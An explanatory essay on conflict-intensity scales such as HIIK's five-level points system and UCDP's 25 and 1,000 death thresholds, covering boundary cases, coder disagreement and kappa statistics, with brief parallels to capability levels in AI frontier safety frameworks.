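# Boundary cases and coder disagreement in conflict-intensity scales, and what they imply for AI capability levels

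## How cases are sorted into levels and how agreement is measured

A conflict-intensity scale is a ranked set of levels, such as "violent crisis", "limited war" and "war", into which researchers sort episodes of political violence. Scholars, governments and aid agencies use the results to compare countries and follow a conflict over time. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the authorities that regulate them, now sort AI models into ranked levels too, and a model's level can determine which safeguards or legal duties apply to it. Anyone who builds such a scale has to define where each level begins and then check whether two people who apply it to the same case choose the same level.

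Several organisations classify conflicts worldwide. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK) uses five levels, from "dispute" to "war", which are defined in its *Methodology of the Heidelberg Conflict Research*. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) collects data on organised violence and classifies conflicts mainly by the number of people they kill. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit, records and maps political violence and protest.

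All three depend on coders, who are people or programs that read sources and assign values or levels by written rules. A UCDP coder, for instance, reads news reports, human rights reports and social media, and records who fought in each deadly incident, where and when it happened, and how many died.

### Order without distance

The levels of a conflict scale form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The term comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classified scales by the comparisons they support. Stevens's standard example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals, where we know which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because each degree is the same size. Counts form a ratio scale, on which 400 deaths are twice as many as 200.

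A dataset that turns death counts into levels therefore loses information. On the Heidelberg scale, level 4 is worse than level 3 and level 5 is worse than level 4, but the steps between them need not be the same size. The numerals indicate only the order of the levels, so any other numbering that keeps that order would work as well.

This matters as soon as someone takes an average. If one country has three regions at level 4, and another has two at level 3 and one at level 5, their averages are 4 and about 3.7, so the first country looks more violent. If the top level is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but the second country's average rises to 5.3 and it now looks more violent. The median, or middle value, is 4 for the first country and 3 for the second under either numbering. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, since he thought they often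 led to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Nobody knows how unequal the steps between conflict levels are.

The levels that AI companies use have the same property. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties the capability levels of the most advanced AI models to safeguards. The developer picks out dangers, such as help with building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and describes a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. These might be tighter security against theft of the model or limits on who may use it. The developer can rank the levels by how much harm a model could help someone do, but it has no unit of dangerous capability to measure the gaps between them. The levels therefore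 don't show that a model two levels up is twice as dangerous as a model one level up, and an average level across several kinds of danger would mean very little.

### Thresholds, reliability and validity

A threshold is the stated condition that separates one level from the next. For example, UCDP counts a conflict as active once it reaches 25 deaths in a calendar year. A boundary case is so near a threshold that the evidence or the wording allows more than one level.

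A small coding choice can decide a boundary case. News reports often give no exact number of dead, so the *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) lists numerical values for common vague phrases, such as 24 for "dozens". If a report of "dozens" killed were the only evidence of deaths in a conflict that year, the conflict would fall one short of the 25-death threshold. UCDP's coders may depart from the listed value when the context warrants it, and they make extra searches for conflicts that are a few deaths below the threshold.

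The value of 24 also illustrates the difference between reliability, which is the consistency of a measure, and validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. If every coder turns "dozens" into 24, the data become more reliable, and Högbladh gives consistency as the purpose of the list. But the true number of dead might have been 30 or 70, and the coders' consistency is no evidence of whether 24 is accurate.

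Validity also depends on the purpose of the dataset. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, argues that both qualities make sense only in relation to what a dataset aims to measure. On this view, even a complete record of all political violence is a poor measure of civil war, because it includes other kinds of violence. Öberg directs UCDP and was replying to ACLED researchers who had criticised its narrower coverage, so he has a stake in the argument, but his definitions are the conventional ones.

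If two coders apply the same definition to the same case and assign different levels, at least one of them is wrong, so poor reliability limits validity. Coders can also agree because they made the same mistake, so good reliability does not guarantee validity.

### Why coders disagree

Two coders may put the same conflict at different levels because their sources report different facts, they interpret the same rule differently, or they apply different rules.

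Researchers can rarely observe the violence themselves. *Data Challenges in Conflict Research*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how they rely on journalists, non-governmental organisations and truth commissions, whose accounts often conflict. Suppose the police report 15 deaths and a hospital reports 40. A coder who has seen only the police figure will place the case below a threshold of 25, and a coder who has seen only the hospital figure will place it above, though both have applied the threshold correctly. UCDP deals with this by recording a low, a best and a high estimate for each event. This keeps the disagreement on record, but it cannot correct errors that all the reports share. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, warn that even high-quality death counts probably contain an unknown amount of bias from the reports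 behind them.

Coders who agree on the facts can still disagree about a case when the wording of a rule is ambiguous. Where reliable figures are missing, HIIK lets its coders grade casualties by keywords in the news. Its list places "large numbers" under both "medium" and "high", so two careful coders can follow it and assign different grades.

The same thing happens in medicine. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each doctor sorted the patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for only 64 patients, or 43 percent. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 cases certain, while the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain. For 33 patients,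 the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist chose "probable". Random errors would not lean so heavily one way, so the two doctors probably drew the line between "certain" and "probable" in different places. However, the Winnipeg doctor had also examined these patients in person and may have remembered things that were not in the files.

Different rules produce disagreement even between coders who make no mistakes. UCDP codes "numerous" deaths as 2, while HIIK's keyword list places "numerous" casualties in its medium band, which runs from 20 to 60. The comparison is a little unfair, since UCDP is coding a single event and HIIK is grading a region's total for a month, but more training would not close such a gap. Minor rules like these may matter more than the headline definitions. In *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined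 cases that ACLED researchers had used to contrast ACLED with UCDP. They traced most of the real differences to auxiliary coding rules and standards for judging sources, and concluded that sourcing and inclusion thresholds were not the main cause. Their finding covers only those cases, and it comes from UCDP's side of the dispute.

The distinction affects what a test of coders can show. In the usual test, coders work separately on the same material with the same rulebook, and the researcher measures intercoder agreement, or how often they assign the same value. This can show that coders read a rule differently, but not that the material was one-sided or that another project's rulebook would have given a different answer.

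### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two coders match. It flatters them when one level is much more common than the others, because they would then match often by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

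A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

Take two coders, A and B, who sort 100 cases into "war" and "not war".

| | B: war | B: not war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: war | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: not war | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The coders match on 10 + 80 = 90 cases, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is the rate expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. Both would say "war" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and "not war" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

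The coders agreed on only 10 of the 20 cases that at least one of them called a war, even though 90 percent agreement overall sounds excellent and a kappa of 0.61 sounds respectable. Most of the agreement comes from the 80 easy cases, which neither coder called a war. A third coder who wrote "not war" every time without reading anything would match coder A on 85 of the 100 cases. Kappa corrects for this, since chance agreement would also be 0.85 and the score would be zero.

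Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on how common each level is. Suppose the coders had again matched on 90 cases and split the other 10 evenly, but the 90 were 45 wars and 45 non-wars. Chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. A dataset in which war is rare can therefore get a lower kappa than one in which war is common, even if coders match equally often in both. Chance agreement is also only a baseline for the calculation, since real coders do not guess at random, least of all on easy cases. For a rare and serious level, the whole table is more useful than kappa alone.

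### Weighted kappa and the verbal labels

Another difficulty with plain kappa is that it treats all disagreements equally, even when a scale has more than two levels. If one coder calls a case "limited war" and the other calls it "war", that counts as much as if they had chosen "dispute" and "war". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that weights each disagreement, so that a difference of two levels counts more than a difference of one. Weighted kappa is usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

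The neurologists' ratings of the same 149 patients give different kappas depending on how disagreements are weighted. Of their 85 disagreements, 64 were by one class, 17 by two and 4 by three. Plain kappa is about 0.21. Weighted kappa is about 0.38 if disagreements of one, two and three classes have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.52 if the weights are 1, 4 and 9, another common choice.

Cohen's weighted kappa uses weights that are distances, so someone has to decide that one miss is, say, twice as bad as another. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the levels, so that decision has to rest on a separate judgement about how much harm each error does. A weighted kappa reported without its weights is therefore close to uninterpretable. For example, if an important duty begins at level 4, a miss between 3 and 4 may do more damage than a miss between 1 and 3, but evenly spaced weights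 would count the miss between 1 and 3 as worse.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, most commonly with the labels that Landis and Koch proposed. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, gives both these labels and an alternative set from Altman in 1991.

Landis and Koch call a kappa below zero "poor" and label the bands above it, each 0.20 wide, "slight", "fair", "moderate" (from 0.41 to 0.60), "substantial" (from 0.61 to 0.80) and "almost perfect". Altman uses the same bands but calls a kappa between 0 and 0.20 "poor" rather than "slight", and calls the top two bands "good" and "very good".

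Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists. The labels form another ordinal scale, with its own thresholds and boundary cases. The two coders in the war example score 0.61, which counts as "substantial" agreement. If they had disagreed on one of the cases that both called "not war", kappa would have dropped to 0.58, which counts as only "moderate". The York text points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.61 may be good enough for a chart of worldwide trends, where some errors cancel out. It is much less reassuring when each verdict of "war" has serious consequences.

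## The five levels of the Heidelberg conflict scale

The Heidelberg scale has five levels, and the first two cover conflicts in which no party uses force against people. In a dispute (level 1), the parties neither use violence nor threaten it. In a non-violent crisis (level 2), at least one party threatens violence, or attacks property while trying not to harm people. In a violent crisis (level 3), at least one party uses force against people, or against property without caring whether people are harmed. The two highest levels are limited war (level 4) and war (level 5).

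The definitions of the three violent levels do little more than rank them. HIIK calls the means and consequences of violence "limited" in a violent crisis (level 3), "serious" in a limited war (level 4) and "extensive" in a war (level 5). Two coders could disagree about whether a month of fighting was serious or extensive, so HIIK adds a points system, which in practice separates the three levels.

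A conflict can enter HIIK's dataset without any deaths. HIIK requires that at least two parties disagree about something that matters to society, and that they act outside accepted procedures in ways that threaten a basic function of the state or the international order. Two countries that argue over a border only before the International Court of Justice do not qualify. *Subnational Intensities of Violent Political Conflicts in 2017* (Stueber and Geugjes, 2019) describes intensity as a characteristic of a conflict rather than a condition for its existence. HIIK can therefore follow the same conflict through years of low intensity, whereas UCDP drops a conflict from its list of active conflicts in any year with fewer than 25 deaths.

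### Scoring a region-month

HIIK scores violence by the region-month, which is one top-level subnational region, such as a province, in one calendar month. A single label for a country and year would hide differences between regions and months. *Der Heidelberger Ansatz der Konfliktdatenerfassung* (Schwank, Trinn and Wencker, 2013) gives the example of Sri Lanka's conflict with the separatist Tamil Tigers, which in 2000 was a war in six months, a limited war in four, and a violent crisis in August and November.

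For each region-month, a coder gives 0, 1 or 2 points on five indicators.

| Indicator | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | light weapons | heavy weapons, limited use | heavy weapons, extensive use |
| Personnel | up to 50 | 51 to 400 | more than 400 |
| Deaths | up to 20 | 21 to 60 | more than 60 |
| Refugees and internally displaced people | up to 1,000 | 1,001 to 20,000 | more than 20,000 |
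| Massive destruction | in none of four categories | in one or two | in three or four |

Rifles, machetes and hand grenades are light weapons, while artillery, tanks and large bombs are heavy ones. The four categories of destruction are infrastructure, housing, the economy, and things important to a group's identity, such as churches or monuments. For weapons and personnel, the coder uses the highest score any single action reached during the month. The other three indicators cover the month as a whole. Deaths include people who later die of their wounds but not those who die of hunger or disease. Only people who fled that month count as refugees.

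HIIK then merges the scores two at a time, using published tables:

1. Weapons and personnel give a score for means.
2. Refugees and destruction give a score for existential threat.
3. Existential threat and deaths give a score for consequences.
4. Means and consequences give the intensity level.

All four tables follow the same pattern, so addition reproduces them. In the first three steps, a sum of 0 or 1 becomes 0, a sum of 2 becomes 1, and a sum of 3 or 4 becomes 2. In the last step, the same three ranges give levels 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

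The points are ordinal, so adding them assumes that the steps between them are equal, which nobody has tested. Going from 50 to 51 fighters, for example, counts as much as going from light to heavy weapons. The scale also combines refugees and destruction into a score for existential threat before combining that score with deaths, which gives refugees and destruction less weight. If 100,000 people flee but few die and little is destroyed, the 2 points for refugees become 1 point for existential threat and then 0 for consequences.

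### The sixty-first death

In a region-month where the parties made limited use of heavy weapons and the largest action involved 200 people, weapons and personnel each score 1, so the score for means is 1. If few people fled and nothing important was destroyed, existential threat scores 0.

If 60 people died, deaths score 1. Adding an existential threat score of 0 gives a total of 1, which corresponds to a consequences score of 0. Means and consequences then sum to 1, so the region-month is a violent crisis. If 61 people died, deaths score 2, which raises the consequences score to 1 and the sum of means and consequences to 2, so the region-month is a limited war.

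In this case the threshold at 20 deaths has no effect, because a month with no deaths and a month with 60 are both rated level 3. The effect of the sixty-first death also depends on the score for means. In the table below, the scores for refugees and destruction stay at 0.

| Means score | Level with 60 deaths | Level with 61 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

Under the top row, a month of mass killing can get the same level as a riot with one death. Suppose 300 men with rifles and machetes killed 500 villagers in one month, and few others fled. Light weapons score 0 and 300 attackers score 1, which gives a means score of 0, so the month counts as a violent crisis. HIIK's yearly rule partly corrects this.

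### From months to years

To set the level for the whole year, HIIK starts from the highest level that any region reached in any month. It then adjusts that level if the conflict's total deaths and refugees for the year are unusually high or low.

| Change of level | Deaths in the year | | Refugees in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from 3 to 4 | more than 360 | or | more than 18,000 |
| Up from 4 to 5 | more than 1,080 | or | more than 360,000 |
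| Down from 4 to 3 | fewer than 120 | and | fewer than 6,000 |
| Down from 5 to 4 | fewer than 360 | and | fewer than 120,000 |

These numbers are multiples of the monthly thresholds. To move up, a conflict must exceed 18 times the monthly threshold over the year, an average of one and a half times the threshold per month. To move down, it must stay below 6 times the monthly threshold over the year, an average of half the threshold per month. HIIK mistakenly explains the first 360 as "18 times 60", which is 1,080, when it should be 18 times 20. The error is almost certainly in the bracketed explanation and not in the rule, because the refugee figure beside it, 18 times 1,000, also uses the lower monthly threshold.

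The massacre of 500 villagers would move up to limited war for the year because it killed more than 360 people. HIIK does not state whether a conflict can move up twice, so it is unclear how a massacre of 1,100 people would be classified.

The month with 61 deaths is a limited war, but if those were the only deaths that year and few people fled, the conflict as a whole drops back to a violent crisis. It would take 59 more deaths that year to keep it at level 4. The level also depends on how the deaths are spread across months. Suppose 120 people die in the same region, with the other scores as before. If they all die in March, both March and the year are classed as limited wars. If 60 die in March and 60 in April, both months and the year are classed as violent crises.

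There is a wide band between the thresholds for moving a conflict down a level and those for moving it up, and yearly totals within that band do not change the level. A conflict with 700 deaths and few refugees can be a limited war or a war, depending only on its worst month. The previous year's level has no effect, since HIIK starts afresh each January.

The rule also favours higher levels, because a high total for either deaths or refugees is enough to raise a conflict's level, while lowering it requires low totals for both. A conflict with a war-level month, 50 deaths and 130,000 refugees therefore remains a war. The thresholds for moving up are three times as high as those for moving down, but this only partly offsets the bias.

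Several conflicts in HIIK's latest annual report, *Conflict Barometer 2025* (2026), fall near these lines. Fighting between militias and the government in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, killed at least 365 people, and HIIK classifies it as a war. The conflict over Balochistan in Pakistan killed at least 623, and HIIK classifies it as a limited war. Both death tolls are inside the band, so the conflict with fewer deaths can be rated higher. If HIIK had found six fewer deaths in Ituri, the conflict's classification as a war would have depended on the number of refugees.

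Pakistan's conflict with Islamist militants killed at least 1,067 people and displaced more than 10,000. On those figures, it was 14 deaths short of the total that raises a limited war to a war, so it must have been rated a war because at least one region-month was at level 5.

HIIK rates the conflict between the United States and Venezuela a limited war. US airstrikes on boats killed at least 65 people in the Pacific and 61 in the Caribbean. The total of at least 126 is just above the 120 deaths needed for that rating without large numbers of refugees. The rating also depends on counting the Pacific strikes as part of a conflict with Venezuela, because the Caribbean deaths alone would not have been enough.

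Decisions like that one affect every yearly total. HIIK does not automatically treat all the violence in a country as one conflict, and Schwank and colleagues count twelve separate conflicts in Sri Lanka since 1945. If HIIK merged Pakistan's two conflicts, their combined toll of 1,690 would make the year a war even if no month had been rated above limited war.

### Where judgement enters

Schwank and colleagues, who helped to write the current method, acknowledge that coders have to rate weapons and destruction by judgement. No number separates limited from extensive use of artillery. Destruction is massive if the damaged object was crucial to its category, and coders may differ over whether one bridge was crucial to a province's infrastructure. Such a difference alone can change the level. If 200 people took part in the largest action, 80 died and few fled, the conflict is a limited war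 if the coder rates the shelling as limited and a war if the coder rates it as extensive.

Coders have to make choices even when an indicator has numerical thresholds. When police fire on a peaceful demonstration, HIIK counts the demonstrators as personnel, because being targeted makes them party to a violent exchange. If 30 officers shoot at a crowd of 500, the personnel score is therefore 2 points. A coder who forgot this rule would give 0. Estimates of crowd size are also often disputed.

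HIIK calls its numerical thresholds "rather guidelines" and applies them only where there are reliable figures. Without such figures, coders use the wording of news reports and a list of keywords. "Dozen" indicates low casualties and "dozens of" indicates medium. If the wording doesn't help, coders may rely on their own knowledge and experience of the conflict. HIIK calls this sequence the "traffic lights of reliability", with published figures the most reliable and the coder's own knowledge the least.

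Ranking the evidence this way is sensible, since the alternative would be to leave out the worst-documented conflicts. But a coder who has only an impression of how many people died cannot apply a threshold of 60 deaths precisely. Two region-months can have the same level even though one rating rests on a hospital's records and the other on a student's familiarity with the region.

The keyword list puts some terms under both medium and high. "Large numbers" appears under both headings for casualties and for refugees, as do "large number" and "battalion" for personnel. In the example with limited heavy weapons and 200 people, a report that "large numbers" died could therefore put the month at level 3 or level 4, and the coder can't use the list to decide between them.

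A second flaw, which is easier to fix, is that some classes in the method text overlap. The text defines low casualties as between 0 and 20 and medium casualties as between 20 and 60, so exactly 20 deaths fits both classes. Exactly 1,000 refugees has the same problem. The diagrams in the *Conflict Barometer* use "≤" and ">" signs, which put both numbers in the lower class, but a coder who works only from the text has to guess.

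Most of the people making these decisions are volunteers. In the International Peace Bureau's *Interview with the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research*, HIIK members describe more than 200 researchers, mostly students, whose texts go through several rounds of internal and external proofreading. Schwank and colleagues describe discussion in regional working groups, followed by three stages of review by experienced staff, academically trained managers and outside experts on the region. Review should catch careless errors and misunderstood rules, but it produces a single agreed value, which does not show whether the first coder and the reviewers initially differed by one level.

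### Five indicators or one

Schwank and colleagues reject deaths as the sole measure of intensity, although counting them would be much simpler. They understand intensity to include both what the parties use to fight and what the fighting does to people, and deaths are only one of the consequences. They also want users of the data to see how conflicts at the same level differ. For example, Sri Lanka's Eastern Province was at level 5 in both August and September 2006, but the indicators behind the rating differed clearly between the two months.

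The best argument for this approach comes from short conflicts that displace many people. *Kein Frieden in Sicht* (Ellerbrock and Hachemer 2014) describes three weeks of fighting around Zamboanga in the Philippines in 2013, in which more than 4,500 soldiers used heavy weapons against about 300 rebels. The fighting killed 255 people, destroyed more than 10,000 buildings and displaced about 120,000 people, and HIIK rated it a war. Ellerbrock and Hachemer, both board members of HIIK, argue that most other approaches would have missed this war because they look only at deaths. That is a little strong, since 255 deaths is ten times what UCDP requires for an active conflict, so a death count would have recorded the fighting, but at a lower level.

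Zamboanga is also a boundary case. The month clearly counted as a war under the points system. But under the yearly rule as HIIK now prints it, a conflict with 255 deaths remains a war only if at least 120,000 people fled, and "about 120,000" could be just above or just below that threshold. Counting displaced people captured a real effect of the conflict, but it also made the yearly classification depend on a round number.

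The 2025 border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand is a less borderline case. HIIK reports 204 confirmed deaths and about 1.26 million displaced people. A scale based on deaths would rank it below the conflict in Balochistan, but HIIK ranks it higher, as a war. The refugee total is so far above every threshold that no plausible error would change that classification.

The objection to using five indicators is that each one gives coders another chance to disagree. If two coders have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each score, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five in only 59 percent of region-months (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). They will disagree about the final level less often, because the tables often give the same result for neighbouring scores. With light weapons, for instance, a count of 40 people gives the same result as a count of 300. But when the scores are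 near a threshold, a disagreement about any one of them can change the level.

Adding indicators can also introduce bias. Ellerbrock and Hachemer note that wars between ethnic groups often involve no heavy weapons. Such conflicts start with a low score for means, however many people they kill, as with the 500 villagers. A death count avoids this problem, but it would have ranked Cambodia and Thailand too low. Which error is worse depends on whether the user wants to compare killing or the wider damage from fighting.

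The best way to keep a boundary case from misleading readers is to publish the five scores along with the level. Readers who can see that a conflict was classified as a war because of one disputed rating of weapons can judge how far to trust the label. If only the level is published, that classification looks as certain as the one for the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### The 2011 revision

HIIK introduced the points system in 2011. It already had five levels before then, under other names. Schirrmeister, in *Konflikte, Konfliktprävention und Konfliktursachen am Beispiel Lateinamerika*, lists them as latent conflict, manifest conflict, crisis, severe crisis and war. Coders chose among the violent levels by weighing the means used, how organised the violence was and how long it lasted. Lasting destruction distinguished a war from a severe crisis. Schirrmeister also mentions that changes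 to the method in 2003 allowed HIIK to include conflicts between two non-state groups.

The revision kept the number of levels but changed how coders assign them. It introduced the five indicators, the numerical thresholds and the region-month as the unit of rating. HIIK had previously rated whole countries and years. Schwank and colleagues expected this to make the data more precise and reliable, and easier for others to check.

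They acknowledge in a footnote that numerical thresholds almost always involve some arbitrariness. They based theirs on the Heidelberg conflict database and on HIIK's twenty years of rating conflicts by judgement, and aimed to keep the meaning of "war" as constant as possible across the change. This was a reasonable way to protect comparisons over time, but it means that the thresholds of 20 and 60 deaths describe where earlier coders tended to draw the line. The thresholds therefore cannot show that those coders drew it in the right place.

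HIIK aimed for continuity but may not have achieved it. Ellerbrock and Hachemer report 20 wars in 2011, the most since 1945, and attribute the number to the Arab Spring and crises in sub-Saharan Africa. Those conflicts were real, but 2011 was also the first year of the new method, which could also have raised the count. The surest way to separate the two effects is to code the same year under both sets of rules.

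### The latest counts

HIIK recorded 359 conflicts in 2025. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *365 Conflicts Globally*, HIIK's summary of the 2024 edition.

| Level | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute or non-violent crisis (1 and 2) | 139 | 156 | 138 |
| Violent crisis (3) | 179 | 159 | 168 |
| Limited war (4) | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| War (5) | 21 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 361 | 365 | 359 |

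HIIK's own publications still differ in small ways. *359 Conflicts Globally*, the press release for the 2025 edition, gives ten limited wars in sub-Saharan Africa, while the full report lists 14. Only the figure of 14 is consistent with the worldwide total of 25.

Three-quarters of the violent conflicts in 2025 were violent crises (level 3). This level covers everything from a single injury to fighting just short of limited war, so the scale distinguishes between these conflicts much less finely than its five labels suggest. Limited wars were rarer than wars in both 2024 and 2025.

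Conflicts also rarely stay at level 4. Of the 25 limited wars in 2025, only ten had been limited wars in 2024, while twelve had risen from lower levels and three had come down from war. By contrast, 23 of the 28 wars in 2025 had been wars the year before. Some of that movement surely reflects real change, since violence in a smaller conflict can grow or fade quickly. But level 4 has a threshold on each side, and the points system rates a region-month as limited war only if its points sum to exactly 2, so a one-point change in either means or consequences is enough to move it to another level.

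## Uppsala's thresholds of 25 and 1,000 deaths a year

UCDP has two levels of intensity, separated only by the number of deaths, while HIIK has five. A conflict that involves a government is "minor" in a year with 25 to 999 battle-related deaths and a "war" in a year with 1,000 or more. Coders don't have to decide whether shelling was limited or extensive, but they still have to judge who killed whom, what the parties were fighting over and which of several death tolls to believe.

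### From one death to a conflict

UCDP builds its conflict data from events, which are incidents in which a government or an organised group uses armed force and kills at least one person at a specific place and time. An attack that kills nobody is not an event, however many people it injures. Sticks, stones, fire and water all count as arms in Högbladh's codebook.

A coder assigns each event to a pair of opponents, which UCDP calls a dyad, and to one of three types of violence. State-based violence is fighting between two governments, or between a government and a rebel group with an announced name. Non-state violence is fighting between two organised groups that are not governments. In one-sided violence, a government or a named group kills unarmed civilians.

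The types of violence never overlap, so coders sometimes have to divide a single operation. UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 as one-sided violence and the attack on the Pentagon, a military building, as state-based violence.

This sorting affects which conflicts are classed as wars, because massacres, which Uppsala treats as one-sided violence, don't count towards the 1,000 deaths. Uppsala includes a villager killed in crossfire among battle-related deaths, but not one whom soldiers single out and shoot. *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Gunnarsson, 2026) reports that one-sided violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before.

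UCDP would not assign an intensity level to the hypothetical massacre of 500 villagers. It would record the massacre as one-sided violence if the killers belonged to a named group. Otherwise, the massacre would fit none of the three types.

UCDP adds up each dyad's deaths for the year and counts a conflict as active if at least one dyad has reached 25. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) gives the example of two rebel groups that fight the same government over the same issue, with 20 deaths each. UCDP records no conflict, although 40 people died. If a rebel movement splits in two, its conflict can therefore stop counting as active without any fall in violence.

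A state-based conflict also needs a stated incompatibility, which is a declared disagreement over government or territory. The rebels must have said or written that they want, for example, to replace the government, change the political system or make a region independent. UCDP arrived at the categories of government and territory by studying the reasons parties gave for organised violence in the 1980s.

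Pettersson acknowledges that a stated aim is no evidence of why the parties are really fighting. Requiring one is still sensible, because two coders can find the same manifesto but might never agree on whether a rebel leader wanted independence or diamonds. But the rule also excludes a group that kills hundreds of soldiers without ever announcing what it wants.

### The choice of 25 and 1,000

Pettersson defines both thresholds without arguing for either, but there are practical reasons for them. Correlates of War, an older American dataset, had already made 1,000 battle deaths the conventional threshold for war, and results are easier to compare if datasets use the same number. A threshold that high misses most small rebellions. UCDP's threshold of 25 includes many of them but still excludes isolated killings.

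The violence itself does not change at the 25th or 1,000th death. The thresholds also ignore population, so 25 deaths count the same in Djibouti as in India. Because a minor conflict can have from 25 to 999 deaths a year, it can become many times deadlier without changing level. A single attack may be enough to cross the lower threshold. Pettersson notes that the Omagh bombing alone put Northern Ireland above it in 1998.

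### A conflict with 24 recorded deaths

UCDP gives three estimates of deaths for each event. The low estimate is the most conservative figure in the sources, the best estimate is the one coders consider most reliable, and the high estimate is the highest one they find credible.

UCDP uses its best estimate of deaths to decide whether to include a conflict. It states this rule in its codebook for non-state conflicts. The rule presumably covers state-based conflicts too, since UCDP builds all its datasets from the same events.

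Suppose a government and a rebel group have four violent encounters in one year.

| Event | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush on which all reports agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clash on which reports differ | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Raid that killed "several" | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack that another group may have carried out | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 41 |

The best total is 24, so the conflict is not active that year, even though the high total is well above the threshold. If a reporter established that the raid killed four people, the best total would be 25 and the conflict would be active. When UCDP is unsure who was responsible for an attack, as with the last one here, it can enter a high estimate alone, with zeros for low and best. If a coder later decided that these rebels carried out that attack and that all 14 deaths were real, the best total would rise to 38.

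The figures for the raid come from UCDP's Vague Number Translator, the list that turns "dozens" into 24. Some of its other values are:

| Wording in the source | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|
| "killed or injured" | 0 |
| "killed and injured" | 1 |
| "a few" | 2 |
| "many" | 3 |
| "scores" | 40 |
| "hundreds" | 200 |
| "thousands" | 2,000 |

Most of these numbers are close to the lowest that the words allow. A report of "30 soldiers killed or injured" adds no deaths, because all 30 may have survived, while "30 soldiers killed and injured" adds one. Five battles in a year that each killed "hundreds" count as exactly 1,000 deaths, enough to make the conflict a war. Four such battles count as 800 and fall short, although they may well have killed more than 1,000 people.

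Högbladh describes this caution as deliberate, and it helps keep exaggerated claims from adding wars to the data. But it also tends to make the counts too low, which leaves some real conflicts below the threshold. UCDP's analysts document each conversion only internally, so users of the public data cannot tell whether a toll of 24 came from a list of names or from the word "dozens". UCDP has used this method only since 2010, and older figures may rest on slightly different conversions.

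Vesco and colleagues tried to estimate how many people probably died when UCDP records a given number of deaths. They surveyed UCDP's coders and combined the answers with a statistical model, which produces a range of plausible death tolls for each recorded number and type of violence. They consider this range more realistic than the one between UCDP's low and high estimates. The new range depends partly on the coders' opinions of their own data, but few people are better placed to know where the gaps are.

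UCDP has more resources for checking its data than HIIK, which relies on volunteers. UCDP's coders are full-time, long-term employees who typically follow the same countries for long periods, and they meet at least once a week to resolve inconsistencies. Software runs more than 50 tests for errors such as misplaced locations and misused death estimates. Only a human coder may change an entry, and a project leader makes further checks by hand. These measures help little when every report of a battle comes from the same army spokesman.

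### The unclear cases

UCDP keeps a separate list of conflicts that remain uncertain after these checks. These conflicts probably meet its definition, but it lacks information on one of three criteria: the number of deaths, the stated incompatibility or how organised the group was. The conflict with 24 recorded deaths could go on this list if coders suspected that more people had died. A case that clearly fails one of the criteria does not go on the list.

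UCDP leaves unclear cases out of its main dataset, and Pettersson warns that the data are biased against conflicts in earlier decades and in less developed countries, where information is scarcer.

Kreutz (2015), in *The war that wasn't there*, examined how the unclear cases are spread over time and found that the 1980s may have had more conflict than the 1990s. That would undermine the popular claims that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the world stable and that warfare suddenly increased when that rivalry ended. On this reading, part of the apparent increase came from better information.

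The "may" in that finding matters because better sources would show that some of the unclear cases were not conflicts. The unclear cases therefore cannot establish that the 1980s were worse, but they do show that the comparison between the two decades depends on how researchers treat missing information. Researchers studying such a trend should run the analysis with and without the unclear cases and report both results.

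### Provisional figures and later revisions

UCDP also publishes provisional events every month. The *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) explains that these include events that do not yet meet every criterion but probably will. Coders mark an event "Clear" if they know the parties, trust the source and have a death toll and a location. State-based events also need a stated incompatibility. Other events carry a warning such as "Check Deaths" or "Check Dyad". If an event has several problems, the warning gives only the most serious one.

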